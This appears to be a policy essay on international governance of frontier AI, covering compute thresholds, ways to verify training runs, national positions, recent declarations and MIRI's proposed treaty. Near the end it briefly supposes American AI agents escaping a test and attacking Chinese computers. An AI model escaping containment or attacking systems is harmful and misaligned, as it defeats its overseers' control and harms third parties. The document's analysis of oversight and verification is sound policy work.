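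Physics also fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Progress in training methods is estimated to reduce it sixfold each year. If the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, shrank at that rate, inspectors would have to look for amounts as small as 1.3 kg after one year and 37 grams after three.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using capability tests to update the compute threshold, but not as the main trigger for oversight, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has imagined. If a new model matched the best earlier one with a fifth of the compute, an expert panel could lower the threshold to a fifth of its previous level. The panel would still need to know how much compute the new model used, which developers usually keep secret.

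AI is better suited to arms control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield points out that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield would let a country import these chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. The proposal assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms, or in training a model across many sites, would weaken the case considerably. This is already a concern, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

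### Checking another country's compute

Existing compute rules rely on developers' own reports. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to confirm a reported compute total or discover an unreported training run. Ansari assessed 20 possible methods of monitoring chips and enforcing limits on them, and found that a treaty would depend most on the least developed ones.

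Cloud companies' billing records are available now and show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But they miss training in a developer's own data centre, and nobody adds up what one customer rents from several providers. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. It has reached 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it.

Even without deception, that accuracy might not be enough. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 large computing jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 19 of the 20 training runs along with 49 other jobs, so almost three-quarters of its alarms will be false.

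Inspectors can also look for the electricity. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, and needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A run lasting 90 days would then need:

| Training compute | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 320 | 450 kilowatts |
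| 10^22 FLOP | 3 or 4 | Less than 5 kilowatts |

A site that draws 45 megawatts is difficult to hide, but one that draws 450 kilowatts could fit inside an ordinary office building. A high threshold is therefore much easier to check than a low one. But power use alone does not show what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that AI training can look like climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

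A more direct method would be to build a meter into each chip. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100 and disable the chip once it had used up its allowance. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to come into wide use. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without meters.

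Ansari does not think that the meters have to be impossible to defeat. The IAEA's seals can be broken too, but not without leaving a mark that inspectors would notice. How reliable the checks must be depends on what a country could gain by cheating. Suppose that a secret training run is worth G to a country if nobody finds out, and that being caught would cost it L. If inspectors detect cheating with probability d, the country expects to lose by cheating when:

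d > G / (G + L)

If a country would gain 10 from an undetected secret run and lose 30 if caught, inspectors need to catch just over a quarter of secret runs to deter it. If the gain is 100, they need to catch more than three-quarters. A government that thinks advanced AI will decide which country dominates the century will value that gain very highly, so the countries with the most reason to want an agreement would also need the most reliable checks.

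Applying a capability threshold would require less information about chips but more about models. Chinese inspectors who tested an unreleased American model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks would learn what it could do, where its defences were weak and perhaps how to build something similar. American inspectors would learn the same about a Chinese model. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons also contain dangerous information, which governments may not want to share with a rival.

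Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can limit the development and use of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. This is plausible for a company that has to open its records to its own government. Ansari's findings are a stronger objection when a government is hiding a training run.

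### What the leaders and the others would give up

A high threshold affects the leading AI country first. If only American companies trained models above it, the American government might regard it as a rule aimed at the United States, even though it would apply equally to every country.

Countries behind the frontier might have the opposite complaint, that a threshold would lock in the leaders' advantage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five countries as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. India has never signed it and has long objected that it permanently divides the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. A ban on training above a certain level would create a similar division if the leaders kept the models they already had. A trigger for oversight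 would do much less to preserve their advantage, because a newcomer could still cross the threshold if it accepted the same checks.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 reflects this concern. It supports testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It opposes exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to cut others off from the AI supply chain. A compute threshold that China helped choose could fit these principles, but Belfield's plan to withhold chips from uncertified countries would conflict with them if the United States and its allies controlled the certificates.

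Chinese policy does not treat capacity as the only source of danger either. The AI Safety Governance Framework that Chinese standards officials revised in September 2025 grades risk by what people use a system for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law with a compute threshold, but a draft is weak evidence of what the government would accept. China could probably add a capacity-based trigger to its own approach, but it would be unlikely to give up its rules on use and content in exchange.

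India's government has focused more on spreading AI than on restraining its most advanced forms. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which its technology ministry published in November 2025, put responsible innovation ahead of cautionary restraint and rely mainly on existing laws. They also call for assessing risks based on evidence of harm in India, which is closer to a harm-based approach than to a trigger based on what a model might do.

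Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, take a similar view in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. They argue that India should choose the smallest model that can do each job, and that its main difficulty is getting access to compute. They also want public AI systems that do not depend on standards drafted elsewhere. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not affect the small models they recommend, so India might lose little by accepting it. Enforcement could cause more trouble, because rationing chips would make it harder for India to get compute.

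Some countries may therefore want help in return for their support. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Barbados in November proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The nuclear treaty similarly promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. Belfield also proposes that an international AI agency should both inspect AI and share its benefits.

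Countries also fear different things. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November about three risks to peace, including the use of AI on the battlefield and the spread of falsehoods. A small model can help to choose targets or write propaganda, so a compute threshold would do little about either risk. A government that worries mainly about these dangers might accept the threshold but see little reason to make concessions for it.

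Military models would also make agreement harder. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. If an international agreement copied this exemption, a government could avoid oversight by moving a training run to its defence ministry. An agreement that covered military models would require governments to show rivals some of their most secret work.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

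Companies have come closer than governments to sharing a trigger. The 16 developers that promised safety plans at the Seoul summit in May 2024 included China's Zhipu AI. Ravindran and colleagues report that the commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose AI that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. So companies in several countries with very different governments accepted a definition based on relative capability, but each company decides for itself how much risk is intolerable.

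At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU tried to go further by agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China did not join their statement. The Paris summit produced no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration.

National leaders revived the idea in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carried the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders want compulsory testing before companies release a model. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The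 first list included Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so support extended beyond Western countries, but it did not include the United States, China or India.

In November, France hosted the signing of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, and said that others could still join. A version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

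The Paris Call sets the most demanding duties. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings. But they set no common limit on risk, and developers must support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

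Guterres wants a worldwide agreement. At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Countries would have to agree on how to measure capability before they could agree on a capability threshold, because a model's score depends heavily on how people test it.

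Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the compact's four aims: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. The announcement does not include a threshold, but the UK AI Security Institute will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could include one. Another advantage of the G20 is that the United States, China and India are all members.

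The initiatives have settled different parts of an agreement:

| Initiative | Trigger | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | Safety plans with limits that each company chooses | None |
| September call | Capability thresholds, not yet defined | Testing before release, and a meeting of states when a model crosses a threshold | A possible new institution |
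| Paris Call | Frontier models, with no measurable line | Disclosure, means of shutting models down, shared incident reports | National authorities |
| Guterres's framework | Frontier systems, not yet defined | Common baselines and tests, not yet written | Independent oversight, not yet designed |
| Manchester Compact | None so far | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | None so far |

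### MIRI's much lower thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a far stricter treaty. MIRI's researchers think that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes stopping progress towards superhuman AI, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

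MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main limits:

| What the treaty would cover | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Must move to a monitored site |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 940 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they think setting them too high would be much worse than setting them too low. They also expected better training methods to make models at the limit more capable by the time the treaty took effect.

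With these thresholds, a capacity-based trigger loses much of its appeal to different countries. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory may have that many, so the treaty would cover academic research as well as a few rich companies. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, because at the recent pace of progress, an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would otherwise take less than 10^24 in about two and a half years.

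The limit on groups of chips would make the ban easier to enforce. Under the same assumptions as before, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small laboratory could not quickly break the ban in secret. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so enforcing the lower threshold would depend partly on small laboratories' honesty.

The United States and China would initially govern the treaty together, and each could veto decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run on site. If other measures failed, members could carry out limited cyber or military operations against a project to build superintelligence, even in a country that had not signed. Governments that already object to the nuclear treaty's two classes of members would have good reason to object to this one.

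Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the treaty's drawbacks. It would forgo useful new abilities, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify much greater sacrifices. A reader who shares that estimate may find the treaty reasonable, but governments disagree about the danger at least as much as they disagree about speech or privacy. They would have to settle that disagreement to adopt a ban at 10^24 FLOP, but not to agree on a high threshold for notification.

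### Agreeing on a trigger, on duties and on enforcement

Countries could probably agree on a trigger first. Several already use one based on compute, and companies from China, Europe and the United States have accepted the Seoul definition, which is based on relative capability. Countries could combine a compute threshold with a list of the most capable models. They would only need to agree that models above the threshold deserved attention, not that all of them were dangerous.

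Agreement between countries on duties is likely to stay limited. Incident reports, advance notice of large training runs and common test methods cost little and reveal few secrets, and most of the recent declarations already include some of them. A shared licence would be much harder to agree on, because each government would have to let others influence which models its companies could build. President Trump opposes robust regulation, and China is unlikely to accept such a licence if the United States does not. Countries that want stricter duties could still impose them at home.

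Enforcement is the least developed part, and better technology would solve only some of the problem. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. The same arrangement for AI could put pressure on most countries, but not on the United States and China, which matter most. Each would have to rely mainly on its own ability to detect cheating and respond, for example by withdrawing from the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments hesitate to use even the powers they have.

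An incident hotline between the United States and China requires much less agreement than any of this, because the two governments need only decide which events deserve a call. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call could help persuade the Chinese government that nobody had ordered the attack. MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty calls for secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs before any negotiation over limits. Each government could then check the other's notices against its own intelligence about chips and electricity, and learn how honest the other had been before it had to admit an inspector.
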